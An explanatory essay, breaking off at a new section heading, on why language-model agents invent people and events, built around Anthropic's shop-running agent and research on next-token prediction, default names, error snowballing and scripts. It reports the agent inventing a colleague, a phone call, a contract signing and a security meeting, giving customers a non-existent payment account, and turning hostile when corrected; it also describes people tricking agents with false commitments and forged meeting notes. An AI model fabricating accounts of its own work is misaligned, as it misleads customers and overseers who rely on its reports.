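# Why language-model agents invent people and meetings

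## The shop agent that invented a colleague, and the terms needed to discuss it

A language-model agent is a program that turns some of a language model's text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a price, and returns the results to the model as more text. These agents sometimes report dealings with people that never took place, such as talking to a colleague who does not exist or signing a contract in person, though they have no body. Researchers call such reports hallucinations, the field's general term for false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. The term also covers wrong dates and made-up book titles, and it does not explain why an agent managing a stockroom would invent a co-worker.

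The best-known case comes from a small snack shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, in partnership with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The main account is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Journalists and Anthropic staff have since added details, some of which conflict.

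### The shop and its owner

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Its role came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation starts. The excerpt that Anthropic published opens with "You are the owner of a vending machine" and gives the agent the task of making a profit, with bankruptcy if its balance falls below zero. It includes a name, an email address, a starting balance and two street addresses, one for the machine and one for the owner's "home office and main inventory". The line "You are a digital agent" appears further down, with a note that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" can do physical work such as restocking. They charge by the hour for labour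 and answer questions for free.

The model therefore had two descriptions of itself, one as a business owner with a home office and the other as software that has to hire people to carry boxes. The two don't contradict each other, but a few weeks into the job the agent wrote as though only the first were true.

The agent could do less in the outside world than its prompt suggested. Its email tool could not send real emails. Messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. *Project Vend*, a short commentary that the programmer Simon Willison posted on the day of Anthropic's announcement, gives a slightly different account, in which staff intercepted and reviewed emails before they reached anyone outside. In both accounts, Andon Labs stood between the agent and every supplier. The agent also had a web search tool, control over the checkout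 prices, and a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, where Anthropic employees asked for products and haggled. Many of them immediately tried to make it misbehave.

Finally, the agent kept notes on things it would need again, such as current balances and projected cash flow. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it tools for this because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the shop's full history would have exceeded that limit.

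The shop failed as a business. The agent sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and when an employee persuaded it to stop offering discount codes, it brought them back within days. It also made up a payment detail during ordinary trading. The shop took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the agent told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. (In *What Is Claude?*, the New Yorker's Gideon Lewis-Kraus writes that the agent itself tended to send money to the imaginary account. Anthropic ran the shop, so its version, the one given here, is probably more reliable.) The agent needed a payment detail and produced a false one, but it did not invent a person.

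### 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent reported a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent's replies turned hostile, and it threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Anthropic describes the agent at this point as "quite irked". The word fits the tone of the messages, but we cannot tell from the episode whether anything in the model corresponds to irritation.

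The exchange continued overnight, and two later accounts add to Anthropic's. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a member of Andon Labs recalls that the agent had become concerned about slow replies. It wrote to him by name, "Axel", thanked him for a productive partnership and said it was moving on to other suppliers. Lewis-Kraus describes what looks like the same quarrel. Customers had complained about unfulfilled orders, and the agent emailed Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping. It added that it had phoned the company's main office to complain. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that the agent seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office. Lewis-Kraus gives no date and does not mention Sarah, but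 his account and Anthropic's both next give the same very specific false address, so the agent most likely made its claim about the phone call that same night.

The address was 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's home in *The Simpsons*. In Anthropic's account, the agent claimed to have gone there "in person" to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. In Lewis-Kraus's version, it recalled appearing in person at Andon's headquarters at that address. The two versions are compatible if the signing was at headquarters, but none of these accounts reproduces the full message log, so the exact wording of the claim and its place in the argument remain uncertain.

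By the next morning the agent was writing as if it were human. It announced that it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, told a similar version in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. In his version, an employee asked about an order, and the agent replied that the employee could come down to the eighth floor and would notice it by its blazer and tie. According to the video, when people pointed out that nobody like that was there, the agent claimed that it had been there and they had missed it.

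It then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Because of the email tool's limits, these messages presumably got no further than Andon Labs.

The episode ended after the agent registered that it was April Fools' Day. In Anthropic's written account the agent realized this by itself, but according to the video someone pointed it out. The discrepancy is small, but if a person supplied the idea of a prank, the agent built its final story on a hint in a message it had just received rather than coming up with it unaided. The agent's internal notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never happened, at which staff had supposedly told the agent that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fools' joke. The agent gave this explanation to baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

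The agent argued when Andon Labs corrected it about Sarah, and it emailed security when employees corrected it about the blazer. It described itself correctly again only after writing into its own notes a false event that explained its earlier false claims and let it drop them.

### What Anthropic does not know about the cause

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered. It notes, without calling this the cause, that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that the agent had discovered some of them. For example, it had been dealing with people through Slack, although its instructions mentioned email. Months later, CBS News asked Graham where the blazer and tie had come from. He said his team was working hard on questions like that, "but we just genuinely don't know."

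Some remarks in the published accounts could be mistaken for explanations of the episode. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, but it is referring to discounts. It also says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in the trial, which describes the shop's overall performance. The third remark is about a different trial. Late in 2025, the columnist Joanna Stern hosted a version of the same agent in her newsroom for The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). After the agent gave away nearly all its stock, Anthropic and Andon Labs said that it might have unravelled because its context filled up. That could also be true of the March episode, but neither company has said so.

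The evidence is thin. It comes from one live business, where a single agent running on a single model dealt with people who argued with it and often tried to trick it. Anthropic reports no rerun of the same messages with a real contact's name added, the word "owner" removed from the prompt, or the notes wiped. Without such comparisons, nobody can say which feature of the situation mattered, and any account of why "Sarah" appeared is an inference from how such models generally behave. Anthropic treats the episode as an illustration of how unpredictable these models can be over long stretches of work, and declines to predict an economy full of agents with identity crises. It called the episode a "strange identity crisis" in its report that December on a second phase of the trial.

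### The terms, applied to the shop

The word *agent* here means a language model running in a loop with tools, so that its text leads to actions. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the research, break the loop into steps. The agent makes a plan from its goal and its current picture of the situation. It carries out an action, the surroundings change, it observes some part of the change, and it updates its memory and its picture before the next round. They write the memory step as

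$$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

where $m_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $a_t$ the action the agent has just taken, $o_{t+1}$ the observation that follows and $L_M$ whatever procedure combines them. The formula is general to the point of being bland, but it does show that an agent's memory has two kinds of input, what came in from outside and what the agent itself did. Writing a note is an action. In the shop, a note about a meeting with security could sit in the same store as a note about the cash balance, whether or not any meeting lay behind it.

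*Context* is all the text the model can read at a given moment. In the shop, it would have held the system prompt, recent Slack and email messages, web search results, and any notes the agent had retrieved. The agent could not read older material that no longer fitted unless it had saved that material in a note.

A *gap* is a fact that the task requires but the context does not contain. Lin and colleagues' formal model allows for gaps by distinguishing the true state of the world from the partial view that the agent receives and must act on. For example, Stern's newsroom machine had no sensors or door locks, and she stocked it and logged the contents herself, so the agent's only information about its shelves came from a person or from purchases on a touch screen.

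The published part of the Anthropic shop's prompt gives Andon Labs an email address and an hourly rate, but it names no member of staff and does not describe how the partnership began. It therefore lacks the facts needed for a message that mentions a named contact or the place where the parties signed their contract. The agent may not have invented Sarah simply because it lacked a name, though. It addressed Axel by his real name during the same quarrel, so it had at least one real contact it could have cited at that point.

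The blazer and tie do not fit the pattern, because the agent already had information about whether it had a body. Its prompt included the words "You are a digital agent". Missing information can therefore explain at most part of what happened in those two days.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model, including its tools, memory files, summaries and checks. In the shop, the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. The email tool with its hidden destination, the note-keeping and the link to the checkout were scaffold. Anthropic thinks many of the shop's business failures came from a scaffold that was too limited, and that better search tools and a system for tracking dealings with customers would likely help. The distinction separates the question of why a model writes a false sentence from the question of why nothing around the model detects it. Nothing in the scaffold that Anthropic describes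 checked the names in the agent's messages against a list of real people.

*Hallucination* has narrower and wider senses. Researchers who study standalone language models distinguish factuality hallucinations, where the output conflicts with checkable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, where it departs from the user's input. Sarah was a factuality hallucination. The agent's claim to wear a tie was both kinds, because it was false and went against the agent's instructions. For agents, Lin and colleagues widen the term to include fictitious or erroneous operations at any stage of the loop, including what the agent perceives, remembers and passes on to others. They do so because an agent may base its next ten steps on a false statement, whereas a false statement in a single answer usually has no further effect. The shop agent told customers to pay into the Venmo account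 it had invented, and the dispute over Sarah led it, within a day, to threaten to drop the shop's only source of physical labour.

*Confabulation* comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill a gap in memory with an invented account and have no intent to deceive. Some writers prefer it to *hallucination* for language models, because these systems produce false accounts rather than false perceptions. The word fits the phone call to Andon's main office, where the agent responded to a denial by adding another recollection, with a street address, instead of saying it might be mistaken. But *confabulation* also implies that the trouble starts in memory and that there is no intent to deceive, and nobody has established either in the shop's case. *Hallucination* implies less, so it is the better default, with *confabulation* reserved for cases where there is reason to think that the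 trouble began with lost or missing memory.

### Four things an agent may invent

The shop agent invented quite different sorts of things, and someone could have caught them in different ways. People who retell the episode tend to treat it as one strange event.

| What the agent invents | Examples from the shop | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Sarah at Andon Labs | Asking Andon Labs who works there |
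| An event | The talk with Sarah, the phone call, the contract signing, the security meeting | The other party, or a log of calls and messages |
| A human life for itself | The blazer and tie, the deliveries in person | The agent's own system prompt |
| A record | The Venmo account, a cartoon address as a place of business | Looking the detail up |

A *fabricated participant* is an invented person of the first kind, someone an agent presents as real and involved in its work but who does not exist or did not take part. The definition covers real people because an agent can also give them a false role. For example, Anthropic's security staff are real, but their part in the April meeting was invented.

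A *fabricated event* is a meeting, conversation, visit or signing that an agent reports though it did not happen. It need not involve fabricated people, as the security meeting shows, and it can be very small. In Stern's newsroom, the agent told one of her colleagues that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found the colleague searching for it. The agent was the only participant in this event, and it would have needed hands to leave the cash.

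The human life is the most conspicuous of the four, and it also appears in settings unrelated to shops. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss the blazer message alongside reports about o3, an OpenAI model that sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes when copying a number off the screen by hand. o3 described itself as someone sitting at a laptop even though it was not playing a shop owner and had no colleague to quarrel with.

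Invented records are the plainest kind of fabrication and probably the easiest to overlook, because they involve no made-up person and lead to no argument. But of everything the agent made up in those weeks, the Venmo account could most directly have cost customers money.

These kinds overlap in practice. "I visited 742 Evergreen Terrace in person to sign our contract" would combine an event, a bodily life and a false record. Separating them still helps when looking for causes, because a theory that explains well why an agent invents a plausible account number may not explain why it claims to wear a necktie.

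### Invention on request, invention by others, and lying for a purpose

Many invented people in a model's output are no cause for concern. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model completing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Linda and David are as unreal as Sarah, but nobody mistakes them for real people and no restocking order depends on them. An invented person is a fabricated participant only when the output presents them as a real person who took part in the work. Characters written for a novel therefore don't count.

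Sometimes the false event comes from the people around the agent. A member of Graham's team got $200 out of the shop by telling the agent that it had already committed to a discount. In the newsroom trial, the reporter Katherine Long went further and posted forged notes of a board meeting that never took place. The agent first told its supervising agent that the notes appeared to be fabricated, but both later gave in. These cases belong to the study of manipulation because the agent accepted a false event that someone else had put into its context.

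A false identity that an agent adopts to get something is harder to distinguish. For example, an agent might sign its emails as a human purchasing manager because suppliers ignore messages from software. It would have invented a person and a human life, and its messages might look exactly like the shop agent's. The difference is in what the falsehood is for, since this agent would presumably drop the disguise if suppliers answered software just as readily.

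The shop episode is unlikely to have been of this sort. The wording of the message about the contract signing does not rule it out alone, because the agent sent it during a dispute over service, when a history of personal dealings might have strengthened its position. But the agent wrote the security meeting into its internal notes, where there was no customer or supplier to persuade. It also promised to appear in the office in a blazer and tie, and the people it told worked there and could see that morning that no such person had come.

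## First view: the model continues the text with what usually comes next

The simplest explanation for the invented Sarah is that the model was working normally. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next, and a sentence about a talk with a supplier usually goes on to name someone. If the context contains the right name, the model will probably copy it. If it doesn't, a name is still likely to come next, so the model will write some other name. On this view, the same procedure produces both true and false reports.

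### How a model picks the next word

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a context, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting the developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or, at a temperature of zero, simply takes the highest-scoring token. It adds the token to the context and runs the computation again on the longer text.

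Every draw therefore depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has just written. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a whole passage $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a context $c$ is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

No step in this loop looks up a name. The scores favour a true continuation only when the training data or the context has made it likely. That is usually enough to get the capital of France right. But the training data probably contains nothing useful about who handles restocking at a small company, so the model depends on its context for that name.

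The loop can't erase anything either. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) make this point about yes-or-no questions in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Once a model has generated "Yes", the word stays in the context, and a coherent continuation has to justify it. If that answer is wrong, the model can still write a correction, but the mistake remains in the context.

### A worked example

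Suppose an agent has written "I discussed restocking with", and its context names no contact. The figures in this example are illustrative. Sixty first names share 90% of the probability for what comes next, and none has more than 6%. The phrase "no one on record" has 2%, and continuations such as "the team" or "our supplier" share the remaining 8%.

The 2% is the product of the probabilities of each word in the phrase. If "no" has a probability of 4%, and "one", "on" and "record" then follow with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.02.

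The model is 45 times as likely to name a person as to say that there was no one. No particular name is likely, though. The sixty names average 1.5% each, which is less than the probability of saying there was no one, and even the most common name comes up at most 6% of the time. These probabilities clearly explain why the model names a person, but there may be no more reason for it to pick Sarah than for a die to land on four.

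If the model completes the same sentence twice from the same starting point, both runs name someone 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). They produce the same name at most 5.4% of the time, because the chance of a match is the sum of the names' squared probabilities, which can't exceed 0.06 × 0.90. At a temperature of zero, however, the model would choose the most likely name every time, and an observer might mistake it for something the model had learned about the company.

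Suppose the draw produces "Sarah", which had a probability of 4%. A few lines later the agent writes "I will confirm the delivery with". The probability of "Sarah" would be 4% again if no name had appeared earlier, but with "Sarah" already in the context it might be 70%, because documents that mention a colleague once tend to mention the same colleague again. The probability of "no one on record" might fall to 0.1%. The chance of getting "Sarah" in both places is 0.04 × 0.70, or 2.8%. If the second draw were independent of the first, it would be 0.16%.

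An agent's own messages can return to it as context in later rounds, so this effect can extend well beyond a single paragraph. Once the model has generated an unlikely name, that name becomes a likely continuation in later rounds.

### Default names

The example spreads its probability over sixty names, but studies of fiction written by models suggest that models mostly use far fewer. In such studies, researchers can collect thousands of characters whose names the prompt didn't specify.

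Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Half the stories had a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages based on sets of pictograms. When the prompts gave no instructions about names, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average.

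Descriptions of a character can narrow the choice further. Voss, in *AI Names*, an undated blog post, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times each to name various characters in a novel. For "a software developer" the model answered "Marcus Chen" all hundred times. Every woman living in York was an Eleanor, although her surname varied. For "the protagonist", a description that fits anyone, the most frequent answer was Mara Chen, with eleven. (Voss had started looking into this after noticing that Claude kept offering "Voss" as a surname, and at first suspected that it had access to the real one. An invented name can belong to a real person by accident, which makes it harder to spot.)

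These results support the idea that invented details are typical, but they complicate the phrase "what usually comes next", because the models' favourite names are not common in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno found Elias about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. They then searched the public training data of one of the models, OLMo 3. The name was rare in the web text that made up most of the data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of training contained any of the eleven words most typical of the generated stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the models' favourite names with official records of given names. In English, Spanish and German, the two top-five lists had no name in common. In French, Leo topped both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the generated characters and only 0.7% of births.

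A model's output is therefore typical of that model after all its training, and it can differ sharply from what people write. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the last stages of training steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult material and so towards lighthouse keepers, but they leave the question open. In this view, "likely" must then refer to the finished model's probabilities, which can't be found by counting words on the web.

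It also limits what anyone can conclude about Sarah. Her name sounds ordinary for an office worker, and it isn't in Voss's lists. But none of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model in the shop, and all of them used fiction prompts. A model that names lighthouse keepers Elias might well name account managers Sarah, and someone could test this by having it complete a few thousand business emails.

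The false address in the shop episode, 742 Evergreen Terrace, differs from a first name, which comes from a large pool of alternatives. It is a fixed string that people have repeated for decades in writing about *The Simpsons*. A model that has learned the string would have little doubt about the word after "742 Evergreen", so text prediction easily explains how the address could come out whole and correctly spelled. It explains less well why a cartoon address should turn up in a business dispute, especially as the agent's instructions contained two usable street addresses. Few exact street addresses may occur often enough in training text for a model to reproduce them, which would make a famous one more likely to appear whatever the subject. But this is a guess, and the example of Elias shows how unreliable it is to infer a model's habits from how common a word seems to be.

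### Tasks that mention things that are not there

Invention is expected in stories but not in an agent's work. A test closer to that work gives a model a practical task that conflicts with an accompanying list of what is actually present.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, did this with embodied agents, which are agents that control a body, in this case a simulated household robot. The model received an instruction in plain English and a list of the objects in the scene. It had to turn the instruction into a set of goals in a formal notation, for instance that the book should end up on the shelf. Starting from an existing set of such tasks, the researchers created mismatches in four ways:

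- They slipped an absent object into the instruction, such as a printer for the robot to avoid while shelving books.
- They deleted a required object from the scene list.
- They replaced the names in the list with synonyms, so that a bucket became a pail.
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so that a robot with laundry to wash had only a table, a cupboard and a plate.

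They tested 12 models on the resulting 2,574 prompts. Their main measure was the share of objects named in the output that were not in the scene. The table shows this share for seven of the models in VirtualHome, one of the two simulators.

| Model | Unaltered tasks | Required object deleted | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 19.7% | 37.6% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 31.7% | 52.6% |
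| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 22.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

In an unrelated scene the correct answer was an empty plan or a refusal, but most models often wrote plans that used the missing objects. Models differed widely. In the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named no absent objects in unrelated scenes, while Gemma 2 9B reached 73.1%. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute some of the gap between the simulators to the instructions. BEHAVIOR describes simple movements, such as putting a modem under a table, while VirtualHome sets tasks such as writing an email, where the model has to work out which objects are involved.

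In their details, the false plans look much like text completion. The simulators label each object with a code, and models made up correctly formatted codes for objects that did not exist. When an instruction mentioned "books" and the list held none, one model supplied two, numbered 1 and 2. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, models tended to put back the washing machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the machine's strong association with the task.

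The instruction in HEAL had already mentioned the washing machine, so the model was repeating a word from one part of its context that another part did not support. By contrast, as far as anyone has reported, nobody had mentioned a Sarah to the shop agent. HEAL therefore shows that a request in the text can outweigh a list that omits the thing requested, but not that models make up participants from nothing. The synonym condition is weaker evidence still, because it counted a model as hallucinating if it wrote "bucket" for "pail".

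The models' written reasoning also fits poorly with the idea that they blindly continue the text. One small reasoning model wrote that the washing machine "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", and then included it. A defender of the prediction view can answer that this reasoning is also predicted text. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the model, having written that the machine wasn't listed, went on to justify including it.

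### Errors that build on earlier errors

In the worked example, writing "Sarah" once made her likely afterwards. Several experiments have tested whether false statements really do encourage more false statements.

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step. One set asked whether any US senator from a given state had ever attended a given college, and the correct answer was always no. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with yes or no more than 95% of the time and gave their explanation afterwards. GPT-4 answered yes for New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When asked in a separate conversation whether Hale had attended that university, it answered no and gave his actual college, Bowdoin. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected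 87%.

Hale was a real senator, and the model gave him a false past that fit its opening word. A lack of stored knowledge can't explain the error, because the model named the right college when nothing in the context favored a different one.

Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so the first wrong word was the model's top choice, not a random draw. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated the errors on the senator questions and greatly reduced them on the other two sets. Where errors remained, an early mistake in the reasoning still tended to lead to more mistakes.

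These are old models, and the questions were designed to provoke a hasty answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in a task with no trick (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Accuracy fell over successive turns, but the length of the conversation alone could have caused this. To separate the causes, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did on turn 100, although the length stayed the same. Several of the largest models were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history but less accurate after one containing errors.

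The explanation from Sinha and colleagues supports this view. Training rewards a model for finding the most likely continuation of its context, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes more mistakes. But they also found a clear exception. "Thinking" models, which further training has taught to work through a problem in writing before they answer, kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models also produce one token at a time from a context that contains the errors, so the token loop alone cannot explain why errors spread. The researchers suggest that training for success at the task may weaken the tendency to continue the context. They also note that the later context left out the thinking models' earlier reasoning, which may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter.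 In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a written counter that rose by one each turn remained reliable where the running total had failed.

In HEAL's unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash named absent objects about twice as often with thinking on (36.0%) as with it off (18.4%), so thinking does not protect against every kind of error. Departing from its own earlier arithmetic may be quite a separate skill for a model from taking into account that a washing machine is missing.

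Arithmetic errors also differ from invented meetings. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a preprint by a single researcher, checked each claim in long factual answers from open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a larger model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Some topics are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if one error didn't lead to another, so Chakrabarti also restricted the comparison to answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. The larger model was much less likely to make an unsupported claim after a supported one (29%, against 74% for the smallest), but its rate rose more after an unsupported one.

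Chakrabarti also reports that the model's uncertainty, measured by the spread of its probabilities, jumps at the start of a fabrication and falls by half within one token. In the worked example, the model is uncertain when it chooses among sixty names. After it writes "Sarah", it may continue with "about the next delivery" as readily as it would after a real name.

Something like this could explain how the shop agent's claims accumulated. Once it had written that it had talked to a colleague, adding a phone call and a signed contract was more consistent with the earlier text than suddenly retracting the claim. But the context also contained Andon Labs' plain statement that Sarah doesn't exist. If text already in the context drives what comes next, that statement should also have influenced the agent, yet its next messages were hostile.

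### What the view predicts

That difficulty leads to the main objection, that the view fits any output. The agent kept arguing, and someone can say that arguments usually continue. If it had apologised and dropped Sarah, someone could have said that apologies usually follow corrections. A model draws every sentence, true or false, from its probabilities, so calling a sentence likely after seeing it adds nothing. The view describes the mechanism correctly, but the same mechanism produces every output, so the view doesn't explain why this output was false and the next one true.

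This view becomes informative when we use it to make predictions in advance. One prediction is that *resampling*, or running the model again from the same point, should still produce an invented person but with a different name. The fiction studies offer rough support. Of Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories, 99.3% contained a named character, while the most common name appeared in about a quarter. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's twenty most-used names, the models repeatedly used other names instead, including Hemlock. In English, the share of characters with a first name found in the official records fell from 52% to 20%, so the substitutes were less realistic. The same pattern can appear with factual questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it was asked to answer only if it knew.

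Llama 3.3 70B used proper names in only 12% of its stories, so we shouldn't predict that every language model will strongly tend to name people. A model may also reuse the same name, as when Voss's software developer was Marcus Chen every time. So if a hundred reruns of the shop's conversation all produced Sarah, the name might have been somewhere in the context, or Sarah might just be this model's default name for such a person. To tell which, someone would have to put the same sentence into an unrelated context and see whether the name still appeared.

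The view also predicts that a model should invent less when it is told explicitly that something is absent, because this changes the text it continues. HEAL comes close to testing this. After a model produced a faulty plan, the researchers sent one of two messages and asked for a revision. The general message said only that the response was inconsistent with the scene. The specific message listed the invented objects and said that the scene did not contain them. Because both messages asked for a second attempt, the difference in results shows roughly what the explicit statement adds.

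In unrelated scenes, Llama 3 8B's first plans mentioned 66% of the absent objects that the researchers checked for. This fell to 59% after the general message and 25% after the specific one. Gemma 2 9B went from 67% to 61% and 35%, and Qwen 14B from 71% to 55% and 42%. So telling the models that an object is absent helps, but their plans still often mention it. It helped much more with objects that the researchers had added to the instructions as distractions, where the specific message brought the figure down to about 5% or less for all three models. The models more readily left out an irrelevant object, such as a printer when the task was to shelve books, than one the task usually requires, such as a washing machine for laundry.

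Even when the invention is removed, the model does not always admit that something is missing. In a scene with a shower and no washing machine, one model planned to turn on the shower. In another case, a model wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then made picking up some clothes its goal. Anyone who tests an agent with the instruction "there is no contact person on record" would therefore have to check what it writes in place of a name, because a drop in invented people could hide a rise in other inventions.

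This view also predicts that names already in the context become more likely, which fits the shop less well. If the name of Axel, the real Andon Labs employee, was in the context when the agent first mentioned Sarah, the simplest version of the view implies that his name was more likely than hers. The published accounts don't show which name came first, but replaying the conversation with his name added just before the false report would test the prediction directly.

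Even a successful set of reruns would not explain why the model finishes the sentence with a named person more often than with "no one on record". The worked example assumed probabilities of 90% and 2% for these, and everything else followed from those two figures. If the figures were reversed, the same token loop would usually lead the agent to report that it had spoken to nobody.

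## Second view: the model fills the places in a familiar social situation

People who discuss restocking usually do so with a named person at the supplier. On the second view, the shop agent's report included a Sarah because the model was completing a social situation that had a place for such a contact. This would also explain the probabilities that the worked example assumed, since people rarely describe a business conversation with nobody at the other end. Unlike name statistics, this view also covers the place the agent gave itself in the situation, as an owner with a blazer and tie.

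### Scripts

The idea comes from research on how people understand stories. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people organise part of their knowledge around hundreds of stereotyped situations, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. They called the memory structure for each situation a *script*. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapt their best-known example, the restaurant:

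- The roles are customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner.
- The props include tables, a menu, food, a bill and money.
- The entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money.
- The scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving, and the actions in them make later ones possible.
- As a result, the customer is no longer hungry and the owner has more money.

Each part is a *slot* that a particular story can fill. A reader told only that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, paid and left can still infer that he ate the lasagna and that he probably spoke to a waiter or waitress.

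Slots come with limits and typical values. The server in a restaurant has to be a living human, may be a man or a woman, and usually wears something suitable (not a suit of armour, for example). Bower and colleagues compare two models of memory. In one, if a story never mentions the doctor's receptionist, the reader fills the role with a typical one, such as a young woman in a white uniform, and stores her in memory. They prefer the other, in which the reader stores only what was in the text and works out the rest from the script when asked. In both models, a person can report things that the text left out.

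### Steps that readers remember but never read

Scripts would explain little if everyone had different ones, so Bower and colleagues first asked 161 students to each list the usual actions in one of five situations. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal listed 730 actions in total, and only four of these appeared on just one student's list.

In a later experiment, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines each. In one, John felt ill, decided to see the doctor, checked in with the receptionist and looked through some magazines. The text never said that he arrived at the office or went in. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down each story as accurately as they could. When they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they wrote down were steps in the script that the story hadn't mentioned. The share rose to 31% when they had also read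 a second story with the same script, such as a visit to a dentist, and was 28% with three such stories.

Another 45 students rated sentences on a scale from 1 (very sure they had not read the sentence) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Stories read with the same script | Sentences from the story | Unstated steps of the script | Other false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
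| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The students mostly rejected the other false sentences, which were also plausible and typically paired a character with someone else's action. They were much less sure about unstated steps that fitted the script.

Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, found that the more typical an action was, the more often people falsely recognised it as having appeared in a passage. People could not tell whether a very typical action had appeared, but they did better with unusual actions. Bower and colleagues likewise found that readers remembered departures from a script better than its routine steps, provided the departure mattered to the character's goal.

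That last finding makes it harder to apply this research to the shop. Being software is very unusual for a shop owner, so a human reader would probably remember the line "You are a digital agent" and grow vague about the routine parts of the job. The agent instead wrote as if the routine parts were true and that line was false. The students' additions were also modest: John presumably did enter the doctor's office, and nobody had to make up a name for the receptionist. The experiments show that people fill in unstated steps and then mistake them for things they read, but they can't show that a language model invents colleagues for the same reason.

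### The model as a character

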